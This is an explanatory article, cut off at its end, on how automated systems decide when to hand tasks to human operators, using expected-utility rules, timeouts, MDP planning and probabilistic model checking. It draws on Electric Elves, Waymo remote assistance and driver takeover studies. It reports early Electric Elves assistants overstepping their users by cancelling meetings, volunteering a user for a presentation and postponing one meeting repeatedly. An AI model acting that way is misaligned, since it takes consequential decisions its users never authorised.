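# When an AI system should hand a task to a human operator: modelling whether and how well the human will respond

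## The decision to hand over and the quantities it depends on

An automated system defers, or hands over, when it passes a task or decision to a person, called the operator, instead of carrying it out itself. Driverless taxis hand over to remote staff, exploration robots to a supervisor, office software to its user, and AI agents to whoever must approve an action before they take it. Whether the system should hand over depends on how well it would do alone. It depends just as much on whether the operator will answer, how soon, and how good the answer will be, all of which the system can only predict.

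A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows what happens when that prediction goes wrong. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm its choice. With nearly a third of the city dark, these requests spiked and created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and expert on self-driving safety, said the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about outages so that they would proceed more decisively.

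Each car at a dark junction could either go ahead on its own judgement or ask a person who might be busy with another car.

### Reasons for handing over

Sometimes the operator knows something that the machine cannot find out. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe Electric Elves, an office system that their research group at the University of Southern California ran around the turn of the century. Each researcher had a software assistant called Friday, and the hardest thing for Friday to decide was whether its user would make a meeting on time. The user had this information, but Friday had only patchy location data and could not keep interrupting to ask.

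In other cases the operator can do something the machine cannot. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, study software that collects readings from wind towers and solar panels. When too many new devices join the network, an automated routine can switch on a spare processor, but can attach only the new devices to it. A technician can also reassign the old devices. In their model the routine adds 80 data requests per second and the technician adds 150, but the technician takes much longer.

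Finally, the decision may belong to the operator by right, because a law, a contract or the owner of the system reserves it.

A person's knowledge and skill are reasons to hand over a task only if the person will apply them in time, so the system has to forecast whether they will. Authority is a reason to hand over that mostly does not depend on this forecast. If a payment needs a manager's approval, the system must ask even a manager who is slow and often mistaken, and the forecast affects only when to ask and what to do in the meantime. In Electric Elves, for example, some users wanted to make certain decisions themselves whatever the calculation recommended, so the designers added constraints that the calculation could not override.

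### The basic rule

Where the system is free to choose, Scerri and colleagues credit Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) with the principle that it should transfer a decision if the expected utility of doing so is higher than that of deciding alone. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, expected utility is just the probability of success, and four numbers decide the matter:

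- r, the probability that the operator answers in time;
- h, the probability that the operator, having answered, gets it right;
- b, the probability that the fallback succeeds, the fallback being whatever the system does, late, if no answer comes;
- m, the probability that the machine succeeds if it acts at once.

The system should defer when

r × h + (1 − r) × b > m.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine succeeds with probability m = 0.80 if it acts at once and b = 0.75 if it acts late, and that an operator who answers succeeds with probability h = 0.95. If the operator answers 70% of the time, deferring succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.89, so the system should ask. If the operator answers only 20% of the time, deferring succeeds with probability 0.79, slightly below the 0.80 from acting at once, so the system should act. The two options are equally good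 when the probability of an answer is r = (m − b) / (h − b) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.

If there is no fallback, so that an unanswered request means certain failure (b = 0), the break-even point rises to 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. An equally skilled operator must then answer about five requests in six, instead of one in four, to justify handing over.

This partly explains why Waymo's practice worked on ordinary days. In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo wrote that its cars send requests even when they can "confidently proceed", that they keep driving and making decisions while they wait, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. In the rule's terms, b is then almost equal to m, the break-even point is close to zero, and a request has almost no downside. In the blackout, r fell because of the backlog. b probably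 fell too, since a car that has hesitated at a jammed junction is already in the way.

Outsiders cannot check how close to zero the cost normally is. Waymo's letter gives no rate of requests, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the senator's office's report based on the letters, found that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

The value of h also needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was loading children. The car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without crashing. The operator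 answered in time, but the answer made the outcome worse, because if nobody had replied and the car had stayed where it was, it would have obeyed the law. The average h over all requests can be high while h for one kind of request is lower than b. The system should not send requests of that kind, however quickly people respond.

Many systems leave out h and r. Scerri and colleagues mention an approach that hands over whenever the machine's uncertainty is high, which uses only m. In the example above, a threshold of "ask if m is below 0.85" would send the request to an operator who answers one time in five, and would do worse on average than not asking.

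### Where the numbers come from

A designer can estimate m by testing the machine, but the other quantities are harder to estimate. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, point out that engineers can model a machine because they designed it, and an environment because they know the field, whereas a model of a person has to cover psychological and social factors that are hard to describe formally. They add that safety analysis has traditionally counted the operator only as a protection against hazards, although "humans fail too".

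The simplest approach is to fix the numbers in advance. *HARPS* (2021), a planning framework for robots that use people as an extra source of observations, gives the human one constant for availability and one for accuracy, which correspond closely to r and h. It spreads the probability of a wrong answer evenly over all the wrong answers, so a person who should report "East" is as likely to report "West" as "Northeast". *HARPS* acknowledges that other models may be more realistic.

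A system can also learn these quantities from records. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an alert policy for a tunnel-exploring robot on 134 simulated missions. Their network learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help, measured by the area explored after past interventions. These predictions are rough analogues of m and h. They report more efficient exploration and fewer unnecessary alerts, both in simulation and in a study with people and a physical robot, with gains for novices and no loss for experts. One baseline rule raised an alert whenever the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds.

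Their treatment of r is weaker. During training, the robot earns a reward of +1 for an unanswered alert if it stays stuck, because it did need help. The reward doesn't depend on whether asking achieved anything, so the robot has little incentive to learn that a particular operator tends not to respond.

### What the rule leaves out

Waiting does some harm even when the answer is good. If c is that harm, measured on the same scale as success, the left side of the rule becomes r × h + (1 − r) × b − c. With the figures above, a c of 0.03 raises the break-even point from 0.25 to 0.40, and a c of 0.15 raises it to 1, where even a certain answer is no better than acting at once.

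The wind and solar example shows the same thing in physical units. Cámara and colleagues describe a strategy that notifies the technician, waits 50 seconds, and starts the automated routine if the job is not done. During the wait, the system forgoes 80 requests per second, or 4,000 in all. If the technician succeeds, the system gains 70 requests per second over the routine. Assuming that the technician needs the full 50 seconds, a rough calculation from these figures gives a break-even chance of success of about 10% if the extra load then lasts ten minutes, and about 48% if it lasts two. The right choice therefore depends on how long the benefit will last, which the four-number rule omits. The rule also reduces everything about response times to the single number r, even though the designer can choose the deadline.

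Asking also affects the operator. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. A car that applies the rule by itself treats r as fixed, but r depends on what the other 42 cars are doing. If every car uses the value of r from a normal Saturday, they all ask, and r drops for all of them. The human success rate also varies. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a drone operator whose accuracy varies with proficiency, workload and fatigue, and *When To Seek Help* (2024) models a human supervisor whose trust in the robot changes with experience and with the robot's requests for assistance.

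Operators also have aims of their own and may not want to help. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that negotiates with its partner over who does which step. The paper assumes that the person can do every step but may decline. For each step, the robot compares its own expected time with an adjusted time for the person. The robot's expected time counts a likely failure as a long delay. The person's time is multiplied by a factor α, because human effort is valued more highly, and divided by p, the estimated probability that the person agrees. Suppose, for example, that the robot's expected time is 60 seconds, the person's time is 10 seconds, and α is 3. If p is 0.9, the person's adjusted time is 3 × 10 / 0.9, or about 33 seconds, so the robot should ask. If p is 0.4, the adjusted time is 75 seconds,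 so the robot should try the step itself. The choice changes at p = 0.5, where both times are 60 seconds.

A language model estimates p, the chance that the person says yes, from the tone of the conversation so far. Dividing by p is crude. A robot that kept asking until it heard a yes would need 1/p requests on average, so the formula counts the full effort of the task for every request, including the refused ones. That seems too much for a quick "no thanks" and possibly too little for a partner who is getting annoyed. In trials with 18 people on three household tasks, the robot's success rate was 50% better than that of a version run by a language model alone, but that result is for the whole system, not specifically for the estimate of p.

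### From a single choice to a policy

Comparing two numbers is not enough if a request changes the operator's state, or if the system can do more than ask once and wait. The usual tool for these cases is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has states (such as "request sent two minutes ago, no reply, meeting starts in three"), the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards or penalties that result. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected utility, where utility is the sum of rewards over all steps. If the machine cannot observe part of the state, such as a person's trust or tiredness, modellers use a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the machine works from probabilities over what it cannot observe.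 Jiang and colleagues model their robot's problem this way.

Scerri and colleagues adopted Markov decision processes (MDPs) after a rigid choice between acting and handing over had "failed dramatically" in Electric Elves. An assistant waiting for its user to respond could hold up everyone else at a meeting. So they had the system plan sequences of actions, which could include changing the arrangements to give the user more time to respond, for instance by telling the other participants that the meeting will start late.

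The earlier figures show why this helps. At r = 0.2, acting at once gives 0.80 and asking gives 0.79. Suppose a message that postpones the deadline doubles r to 0.4 but reduces the expected value by 0.01. Postponing and then asking gives 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.01 = 0.82. This is better than acting or asking at once, but a rule that compares only those two options leaves it out.

### In the loop and on the loop

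Two common terms describe the operator's role in such a process. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, call a setup human-in-the-loop when people take an active part in the system's operation, and human-on-the-loop when they supervise and intervene only when necessary. If the operator does not respond, an agent that needs approval for each action stops, while an agent whose supervisor only has a stop button carries on.

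With a supervisor on the loop, the machine acts without waiting for approval, and the human contributes only by catching errors. If the machine succeeds 80% of the time and the supervisor stops 30% of its failures but never a good action, 86% of cases end well, counting a stopped failure as a good outcome. The forecast must then cover whether the supervisor is watching and will notice an error. Chiodo and colleagues warn that supervisors in this comparatively passive role may be especially prone to fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without adequate checking.

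Real systems often mix the two. Waymo's agents do not monitor the cars, so they are not supervisors on the loop. They answer questions, but the car may go ahead without an answer or reject the one it gets. For such cases, Chiodo and colleagues call a query to a human "real" only if different answers can lead to different results. The question about the school bus was real by that test.

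## Waiting for an answer: response times, deadlines and fallbacks

The basic deferral rule takes the deadline as given, but the system often has to choose how long to wait. A longer wait allows more good answers to arrive but delays everything that depends on the decision.

### The five-minute timeout in Electric Elves

The first version of the Electric Elves assistants learned from their users when to ask. Whenever a decision came up, the assistant, called Friday, recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the replies into two decision trees (branching sets of if-then rules), one to choose the action and one to determine whether to hand the decision to the user.

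Scerri and colleagues report that early tests went well, but an assistant that had handed a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for a reply. The researchers added a timeout, so that the assistant acted by itself after five minutes without a reply. This helped, but the system still made mistakes once it ran around the clock. Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the timeout forced a decision. Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director and, another time, volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. One assistant postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

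The response times the researchers later estimated partly explain the trouble with the timeout. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box at their workstation, an hour to answer a message on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, as the researchers assumed, 37% of workstation requests and 92% of handheld requests are still unanswered after five minutes. So when a user was away from the desk, the assistant nearly always waited five minutes and then decided alone.

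### Planning the whole sequence

Scerri and colleagues call the second version's planned sequences transfer-of-control strategies. Each step in a strategy either gives the decision to someone (a person or the machine itself) or changes the team's commitments. They write H for asking the human, A for the machine acting alone, and D for a change of commitments such as postponing a meeting. H(5)A, the strategy that failed, means "ask, wait up to five minutes, then act". HDHA means "ask, postpone the meeting if there is no answer, ask again, then act". The sequence ends as soon as whoever holds the decision makes it.

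To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each from four functions of time:

- P(t), how likely the operator is to answer at time t after the request;
- Q(t), the expected value of the operator's decision at that time, allowing for mistakes and what they would cost;
- B(t), the expected value of the machine's own decision, which is the fallback;
- W(t), the total cost of having waited until t.

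An answer at time t is worth Q(t) − W(t). If the machine takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [B(T) − W(T)],

where S(T) is the probability that no answer has come by T. The integral adds up the value of all the answers that could arrive in time, each weighted by its likelihood, and the last term covers the fallback. As a small example, let the operator's decision be worth 10, the fallback 0, and each minute of waiting cost 1. The operator has a 30% chance of answering after one minute and a 20% chance of answering after three, and the machine gives up after five. The expected utility is 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.5 × (−5) = 1.6. Acting at once is worth 0, so asking is better even though half the requests go unanswered.

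Postponing changes the waiting cost. If the machine postpones a meeting by v minutes at time d, for a price k, the cost of waiting until t becomes

W(d) + [W(t − v) − W(d − v)] + k.

The first term is the cost up to the postponement, and the bracket is the cost added afterwards, which grows only as fast as it did v minutes earlier. Suppose that the waiting cost doubles every five minutes, from 1 at the request to 8 after 15 minutes and 16 after 20. At minute 15, the assistant postpones the meeting by 15 minutes, which adds 3 for the disruption to everyone's diary. If the user answers at minute 20, the total is 8 + (2 − 1) + 3 = 12, compared with 16 without the postponement. If the user answers at minute 16, the total is 11.1, compared with 9.2 without it.

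Scerri and colleagues find that postponing helps most when the user is moderately likely to answer, because a prompt user does not need the extra time and an absent one will not use it. They also prove that any number of postponements can be optimal under some combination of penalties and response times, so no fixed number is best in every case.

### When to stop waiting

The best moment to take the decision back follows from the formula. Let Q and B be constant, so that an answer always brings the same gain, Q − B, over the fallback. Waiting a moment longer brings a small chance of that gain and costs a little more waiting. The machine should therefore go on waiting as long as

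P(t) / S(t) > (waiting cost per minute) / (Q − B).

The left side is the hazard rate, the chance of an answer per minute given that none has come so far. Differentiating EU(T) gives the same condition. If the hazard rate falls over time while the loss from waiting per minute stays the same, the machine should stop waiting when the rate drops below the ratio on the right.

The rate falls whenever the system does not know if anyone is there. Suppose that 60% of operators are present and answer after two minutes on average, with a constant chance of answering in each moment (an exponential distribution), and that the other 40% never answer. A human decision brings a gain of 10, and waiting costs 1 a minute, so the threshold is 1/10 = 0.1 per minute. With x standing for e^(−t/2), the share of present operators who have not yet answered, the hazard rate is

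0.3x / (0.4 + 0.6x).

It starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.1 when x = 1/6, at t = 2 × ln 6, or about 3.6 minutes. By then five-sixths of the operators who are present have answered, so half of all requests have been answered.

| Timeout | Requests answered | Average wait | Net gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 24% | 0.9 min | 1.5 |
| 2 min | 38% | 1.6 min | 2.2 |
| 3.6 min | 50% | 2.4 min | 2.6 |
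| 5 min | 55% | 3.1 min | 2.4 |
| 10 min | 60% | 5.2 min | 0.8 |
| 15 min | 60% | 7.2 min | −1.2 |

Timeouts near the optimum work nearly as well, so a designer who sets the timeout at five minutes loses little. If the timeout is longer than about 12 minutes, the system would do better never to ask.

The timeout exists because the longer an operator goes without answering, the less likely it is that they are present. The probability that the operator is present starts at 60% and falls to 20% after 3.6 minutes without an answer. Present operators answer at a rate of 0.5 per minute, and multiplying that by 20% gives the threshold of 0.1 per minute. If the system put the probability at 20% from the start, it should not ask at all.

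Detecting presence can therefore also be worth more than tuning the timeout. If the machine could tell who was there, it would act at once for the absent 40% and wait as long as necessary for the rest, losing an average of 2 per wait. The net gain would be 0.6 × (10 − 2) = 4.8, nearly double the 2.6 from the best timeout.

Now suppose that everyone is present and answers after two minutes on average, with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 per minute. However long the operator has been silent, the expected remaining wait is still two minutes, so waiting is as good a bet as it was at the start and there is no finite timeout. If the constant rate were below 0.1, the system should not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their model. They find that with a constant answering rate and waiting costs that do not accelerate, a system that was right to hand over a decision should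 never take it back.

In their own office model, the answering rate is constant, and the timeout arises because the per-minute penalty for keeping a full meeting room waiting keeps rising. With a gain of 10 from an answer and an average response time of five minutes, another minute's wait has an expected gain of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the assistant should stop waiting once the penalty for that minute exceeds 2. If the penalty starts at 0.5 a minute and doubles every five minutes, this happens after ten minutes. A user on a handheld takes an hour on average to respond, so a minute's wait has an expected gain of only 10/60, or about 0.17, and the assistant should not wait at all.

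When the hazard rate rises before it falls, the rule can make a machine stop waiting too soon. Nobody can read and answer a question in the first half second, so a machine that considered only the next moment would give up immediately. It has to compare whole timeouts, as the table does. The same test applies to the fixed 50-second limit on the technician in the wind and solar example.

### The working version

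The MDP in Electric Elves can allow for changes in a person's whereabouts while the machine waits, which a timeout chosen at the start cannot. Its basic state records who holds the decision, whether that person has answered, and the time. In each state the machine can transfer the decision, wait, or change the commitments. If the person answers while the machine waits, the process ends and earns the value of that person's decision. Otherwise it moves to the next time step and incurs a penalty for the interval. Postponing sets the clock back but also carries a penalty.

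The probability of an answer in the next interval has to be conditional on no answer having arrived yet. The paper's transition table gives the area under P(t) for the interval without dividing by S(t). In the illustration above, the chance of an answer between minutes three and four is 5% when calculated at the start, but 10% once the machine has waited three minutes without an answer. A planner that used the undivided figure would give up after 2.2 minutes instead of 3.6.

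For meetings, the researchers added the user's location, the meeting's status and the postponements so far. This produced about 2,800 states per meeting, mostly because they divided time into very fine steps. The rewards covered the value of the meeting with and without the user, a penalty for keeping people waiting, and a penalty for asking the user, which was higher for a mobile phone than for a workstation. One resulting policy asks the user, waits, and postpones the meeting by 15 minutes if the user has not replied by a certain point. Some users added a constraint that prevented their assistants from moving meetings into the lunch hour.

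The human model has two weaknesses. It assumes that a user who replies is always right, so a user who asks for a 15-minute delay will arrive 15 minutes later. It also assumes a constant answering rate, which Scerri and colleagues call a reasonable approximation for people who move around, but they report only average response times, not the distribution needed to test this.

### What the deployment found

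Ten people in the research group used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of these changes without being told to. The assistants also ran auctions to find presenters for research meetings and assigned five of seven slots automatically. A person assigned the other two in unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

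Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier catastrophic mistakes recurred and that the remaining errors were typically requests made a few minutes too early. This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the users included the three researchers. The new reward function also effectively forbade a fourth postponement of any meeting, so one of the old mistakes could not recur. Some people adapted by coming to meetings a minute or two early in case their assistant treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

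In the researchers' calculations, the best strategy depended on the situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once scored 14.8, asking with a timeout 41.9, and asking with one postponement 42.05. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, acting at once and asking with a timeout tied at 14.6, and a postponement lowered the score to 7.7. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the first case and about −2 × 10¹⁷ in the second. These extreme scores result from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only the ranking is worth taking seriously.

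The deployed policy largely followed that ranking, but in four of the six situations compared, it began by postponing twice. Scerri and colleagues attribute this to the value of waiting for better information about where the user was, a value the simple formula leaves out.

A planner is unnecessary when conditions hardly change from one decision to the next. The researchers replaced the auction planner with three lines of code that sent a request, waited and then acted. On records of three past auctions, the planner closed bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the short program closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

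They also generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers and found that the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When waiting did almost no harm, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the most capable person and leave it with them. When waiting was very harmful, it was to give that person a brief chance to respond and then act. Longer sequences of transfers were useful between these extremes.

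### Takeover times in driving

There is much more data on response times for drivers whose car asks them to take back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

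Drivers' mean response time, averaged over 520 experimental conditions, was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation measures variation between the condition means, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, not variation among drivers. Within conditions, response times varied more among drivers when the mean was longer (correlation 0.82). In one study, where drivers had to brake at a red stop sign, the mean was 0.87 seconds and the standard deviation 0.24 seconds. In another, where they had a 60-second countdown, the mean was 19.8 seconds and the standard deviation 9.3 seconds.

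Distraction slows drivers most when it occupies their hands. In comparisons within the same study, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the response on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29. Drivers who had their eyes closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do, though few studies tested this. With practice, people responded a full second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. A driver who gets a first real request after months of uneventful travel is probably slower than a practised participant who expects one.

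Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to respond when they had a larger time budget, meaning more time before the car reaches its limit. The stopping rule above assumes that the response curve stays fixed when the designer moves the deadline. In driving, the curve shifts with the deadline, so an extra three seconds of warning adds less than three seconds of margin.

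The extra time may still improve the response. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, more variation in lane position and a moderate increase in crash rates. These are correlations, and a dangerous situation could cause both the haste and the crash. Still, they suggest that the value of a human decision changes over time, whereas the simple stopping rule assumes it is constant. The two reviews disagree on how urgency and traffic relate to takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found shorter times in urgent situations and longer ones when drivers had other traffic to consider, but the review of 51 studies associates urgent requests with longer times and heavy traffic with shorter ones.

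A late answer in an office may delay colleagues by a few minutes, but when a car reaches the limit of what its software can handle, the fallback may be no better than braking in the lane. The share of drivers who miss the deadline is therefore the important measure, and the mean response time is a poor guide to it. If drivers have ten seconds to take over, and 98 in 100 do so in 2.5 seconds while the other two need 12, the mean is only 2.7 seconds but two in 100 miss the deadline. A group in which everyone takes 3.5 seconds has a slower mean, but no one misses the deadline.

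Distraction also increases the share of very late responses by more than its effect on the mean suggests. If individual response times follow a skewed (log-normal) distribution with a standard deviation of 40% of the mean, a figure between those of the two studies just quoted, then about 0.4% of drivers need more than seven seconds when the mean is 2.7 seconds. Adding the 1.33 seconds for a handheld device raises the mean by half, but it raises the share of drivers who need more than seven seconds roughly thirteenfold, to about 5%.

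Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also caution that the meta-analysis uses means, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so the average leaves them out. A designer therefore needs the proportion of drivers who respond within each possible time budget, counting non-responders in the total, and has to plan a fallback for the rest.

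### Planning in continuous time

Deadlines of a few seconds are also a problem for the planner used in Electric Elves, because it divides time into steps. With coarse steps it can miss the right moment to act, and with fine steps there are too many states to manage. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) avoids the steps by calculating the value of each action as a continuous function of the time left. In its fire-fighting simulation, the machine leaves a decision with the human while more than 3.6 seconds remain, then takes it back. If the machine holds the decision, it hands it to the human only while more than 3.9 seconds remain.

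*RIAACT* also drops the assumption that the human is always right. When the machine estimates that a human decision is harmful, it can take time to try to resolve the disagreement. In the simulation, this saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision, but the advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve.

The human in those trials was also simulated. Schurr and colleagues modelled human decision times as a normal distribution with a mean of three seconds and a standard deviation of one second, so about one decision in 700 would take longer than six seconds. If real operators' response times have a longer tail, as drivers' do, or if operators sometimes fail to answer, the switching points will be wrong by much more than a few tenths of a second, even though the planner calculates them to that precision.

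## Checking a hand-over rule with probabilistic verification

The planners in Electric Elves and *RIAACT* search for a good policy. A designer responsible for the system also needs to know how often that policy will lead to a good outcome across all possible sequences of events. Probabilistic model checking takes a model of the system and a precisely stated requirement, and calculates the relevant probability or average reward, either exactly or to a chosen precision. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) surveys the method and two programs that implement it, PRISM for models with one decision-maker and PRISM-games for models with several.

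### Building the model

The designer writes each part of the system as a module, which is a small set of states with rules for moving between them. We can reuse the earlier example, in which the operator is right 95% of the time and the machine's late decision succeeds 75% of the time. This time, the machine has already sent its request and can reconsider every minute.

- The machine module has one choice each minute: keep waiting or take the decision back.
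- The operator module answers in any given minute with probability 0.5, and the answer is right with probability 0.95.
- The environment module holds a deadline that nobody knows in advance. Each minute without an answer carries a 5% chance that the case is lost.

The program combines the modules into a single MDP, whose states are the possible combinations of the modules' states. Here a minute of waiting ends in success with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and in failure with probability 0.05, half from wrong answers and half from missed deadlines. The case stays open for another minute with the remaining probability of 0.475.

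### Stating a requirement and solving it

Suppose the case must end in success with probability at least 0.90. In PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), a formal language for statements of this kind, the requirement reads

P≥0.90 [F success],

where F means "eventually". Writing F≤10 instead would demand success within ten steps. PRISM extends the language to expected rewards. If each minute of waiting counts as a reward of 1, the requirement that the wait should average no more than two minutes reads

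R≤2 [F closed].

Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish two uses of such formulas. Verification checks whether the requirement holds under every policy the machine could follow, and synthesis searches for one policy that meets it. The limit on waiting passes verification, because even a machine that never takes the decision back waits only 1/0.525, or 1.9 minutes, on average. The success requirement fails, because a machine that takes the decision back immediately succeeds only 75% of the time. Some other policy may still meet it, so the designer computes the highest achievable probability, written Pmax=? [F success].

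PRISM usually finds this number by value iteration, which works backwards from the end. With one step left, the machine does best to take the decision back, which succeeds with probability 0.75. With two steps left, waiting gives 0.475 + 0.475 × 0.75 = 0.831. Repeating the calculation gives 0.870, 0.888, 0.897 and 0.901, and the values approach 0.905. The best policy is therefore to keep waiting, which meets the requirement. Asking was also the right first step, since acting at once would have succeeded 80% of the time.

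The rule for stopping the calculation can change the result. A program that stopped once the value changed by less than 0.01 between rounds would report 0.897 and wrongly reject the requirement. Some variants avoid this by also calculating an upper bound and stopping only when the two bounds are close. The problem does not arise if the requirement has a step limit, because a limit of ten steps needs exactly ten rounds.

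Simulation plays out one sequence of events at a time. Wang and Pinto describe it as testing a system in given scenarios, whereas verification proves that a property holds in every environment the model includes. Statistical model checking lies between the two. It draws random sequences from the same formal model that verification uses and reports an estimate with a confidence interval. This is fast, but it is poor at finding rare events. If one case in a million ends in disaster, 25,000 random runs have a 97.5% chance of containing no disaster.

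### Three places for the operator

So far the model has represented the operator with fixed probabilities. The result of 0.905 means that about nine in ten cases will end well if the operator behaves as modelled.

The operator can also be a player with choices of their own. The model is then a stochastic game, and Cámara and colleagues use one for their wind and solar technician. Requirements for games need a further symbol, which the language rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards) supplies. The formula

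⟨⟨machine⟩⟩ P≥0.90 [F success]

means that the machine has a strategy that achieves the requirement whatever the operator does. Adding the operator's name inside the brackets makes the two a coalition, and the formula then means that they can achieve it together.

Let the operator in the example choose each minute whether to answer, with answers still right 95% of the time.

| Operator modelled as | Best guaranteed success after the request | Is 0.90 met? |
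|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 0.905 | Yes |
| Opponent | 0.75 | No |
| Partner in a coalition | 0.95 | Yes |

An opponent would never answer, so the machine should take the decision back immediately, and it would have done better not to ask. The guarantee would stay at 0.75 even if the opponent could deliberately give wrong answers, because the machine does not have to wait for an answer. This is the strongest kind of guarantee because it does not depend on the operator's goodwill. It suits requirements such as "the car does not hit anything, whatever the remote agent replies". It is useless for deciding when to ask for help, because an opponent would not give any.

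The coalition result shows only that success is possible. It assumes that the operator will carry out their half of the best joint plan, which here means answering in the first minute. A designer can use the result to rule out training and staffing as remedies if even a perfect operator could not reach 0.90.

Most operators fall somewhere between opponent and perfect partner, and PRISM-games can also handle players with separate aims. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Suppose both players value success at 1, but the effort of answering lowers the operator's payoff by 0.3. In one equilibrium the machine waits and the operator answers, which gives the machine 0.95 and the operator 0.65. In another the machine takes the decision back because the operator will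 not answer, and the operator stays silent because the machine will act anyway, so each gets 0.75. The program would report the first, because its total is 1.60 against 1.50. A real operator might well settle on the second, which gives them a higher payoff.

These games also assume that every player can see the whole state, including anything the model records about the operator's attention or tiredness. If the machine has to infer that state, even a model with one decision-maker becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). No algorithm can then decide in every case whether a requirement without a time limit is met, so the available tools compute lower and upper bounds instead. For games with hidden states, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report little progress towards practical methods, and none of the models they survey includes players who learn and adapt.

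### Ranges instead of single numbers

The probabilities for the operator are estimates, and a designer may have only a range. In the original version of the example, with a single deadline and a probability r of an answer in time, success has probability

0.95r + 0.75(1 − r) = 0.75 + 0.20r.

If r is between 0.6 and 0.9, the probability of success is between 0.87 and 0.93. It meets a requirement of 0.90 only if r is at least 0.75.

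A parametric model keeps r as a symbol, and the program returns the formula. The designer can read the threshold from it and set a staffing target of at least three in four requests answered in time. An interval model replaces the number with the range 0.6 to 0.9, and the program calculates the worst case, 0.87, and reports that the requirement is not met.

The two kinds of model can give different results when the same probability is used more than once. Suppose a job needs two confirmations, and the system is left in a half-changed state if the operator gives the first but not the second. The parametric model treats r as unknown but fixed, so the probability of a half-changed state is r(1 − r), which is at most 0.24 within the range. The interval model allows r to differ between the two requests, so its worst case is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the limit were 0.30, the rule would pass in the parametric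 model and fail in the interval model. The parametric model suits an operator whose reliability is steady but not yet measured, while the interval model suits one whose reliability may change during the shift.

Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, separate two questions about such models. Feasibility is the question of whether some parameter value meets the requirement, and verification is the question of whether all values do. In the example, some values meet it but others don't. Programs can often check an MDP with fixed numbers efficiently, but deciding feasibility for a parametric one is at least NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The problem is easier if the result only rises or only falls as the parameter grows. Success in the single-deadline example can only rise with r, so checking r = 0.6 settles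 the whole range.

### Calling the driver in time

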